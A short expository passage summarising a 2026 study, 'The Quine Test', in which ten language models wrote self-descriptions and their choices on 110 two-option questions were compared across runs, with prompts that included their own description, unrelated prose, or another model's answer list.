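Existing language models are less contrary than Bob, but reading about themselves does change what they choose. In *The Quine Test*, Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026) had ten models write descriptions of themselves, then measured their choices on 110 two-option questions. On a scale where 1 means identical choices, a fresh run of a model matched its earlier choices at 0.979, but at 0.918 if it first read its own description. Unrelated prose of about the same length had almost as large an effect on average, so most of the change may come from adding any text to the prompt. In contrast, when other models read a list of one model's answers to the 110 questions, they matched that model's choices at about 0.96, much as a run that follows its forecast would.
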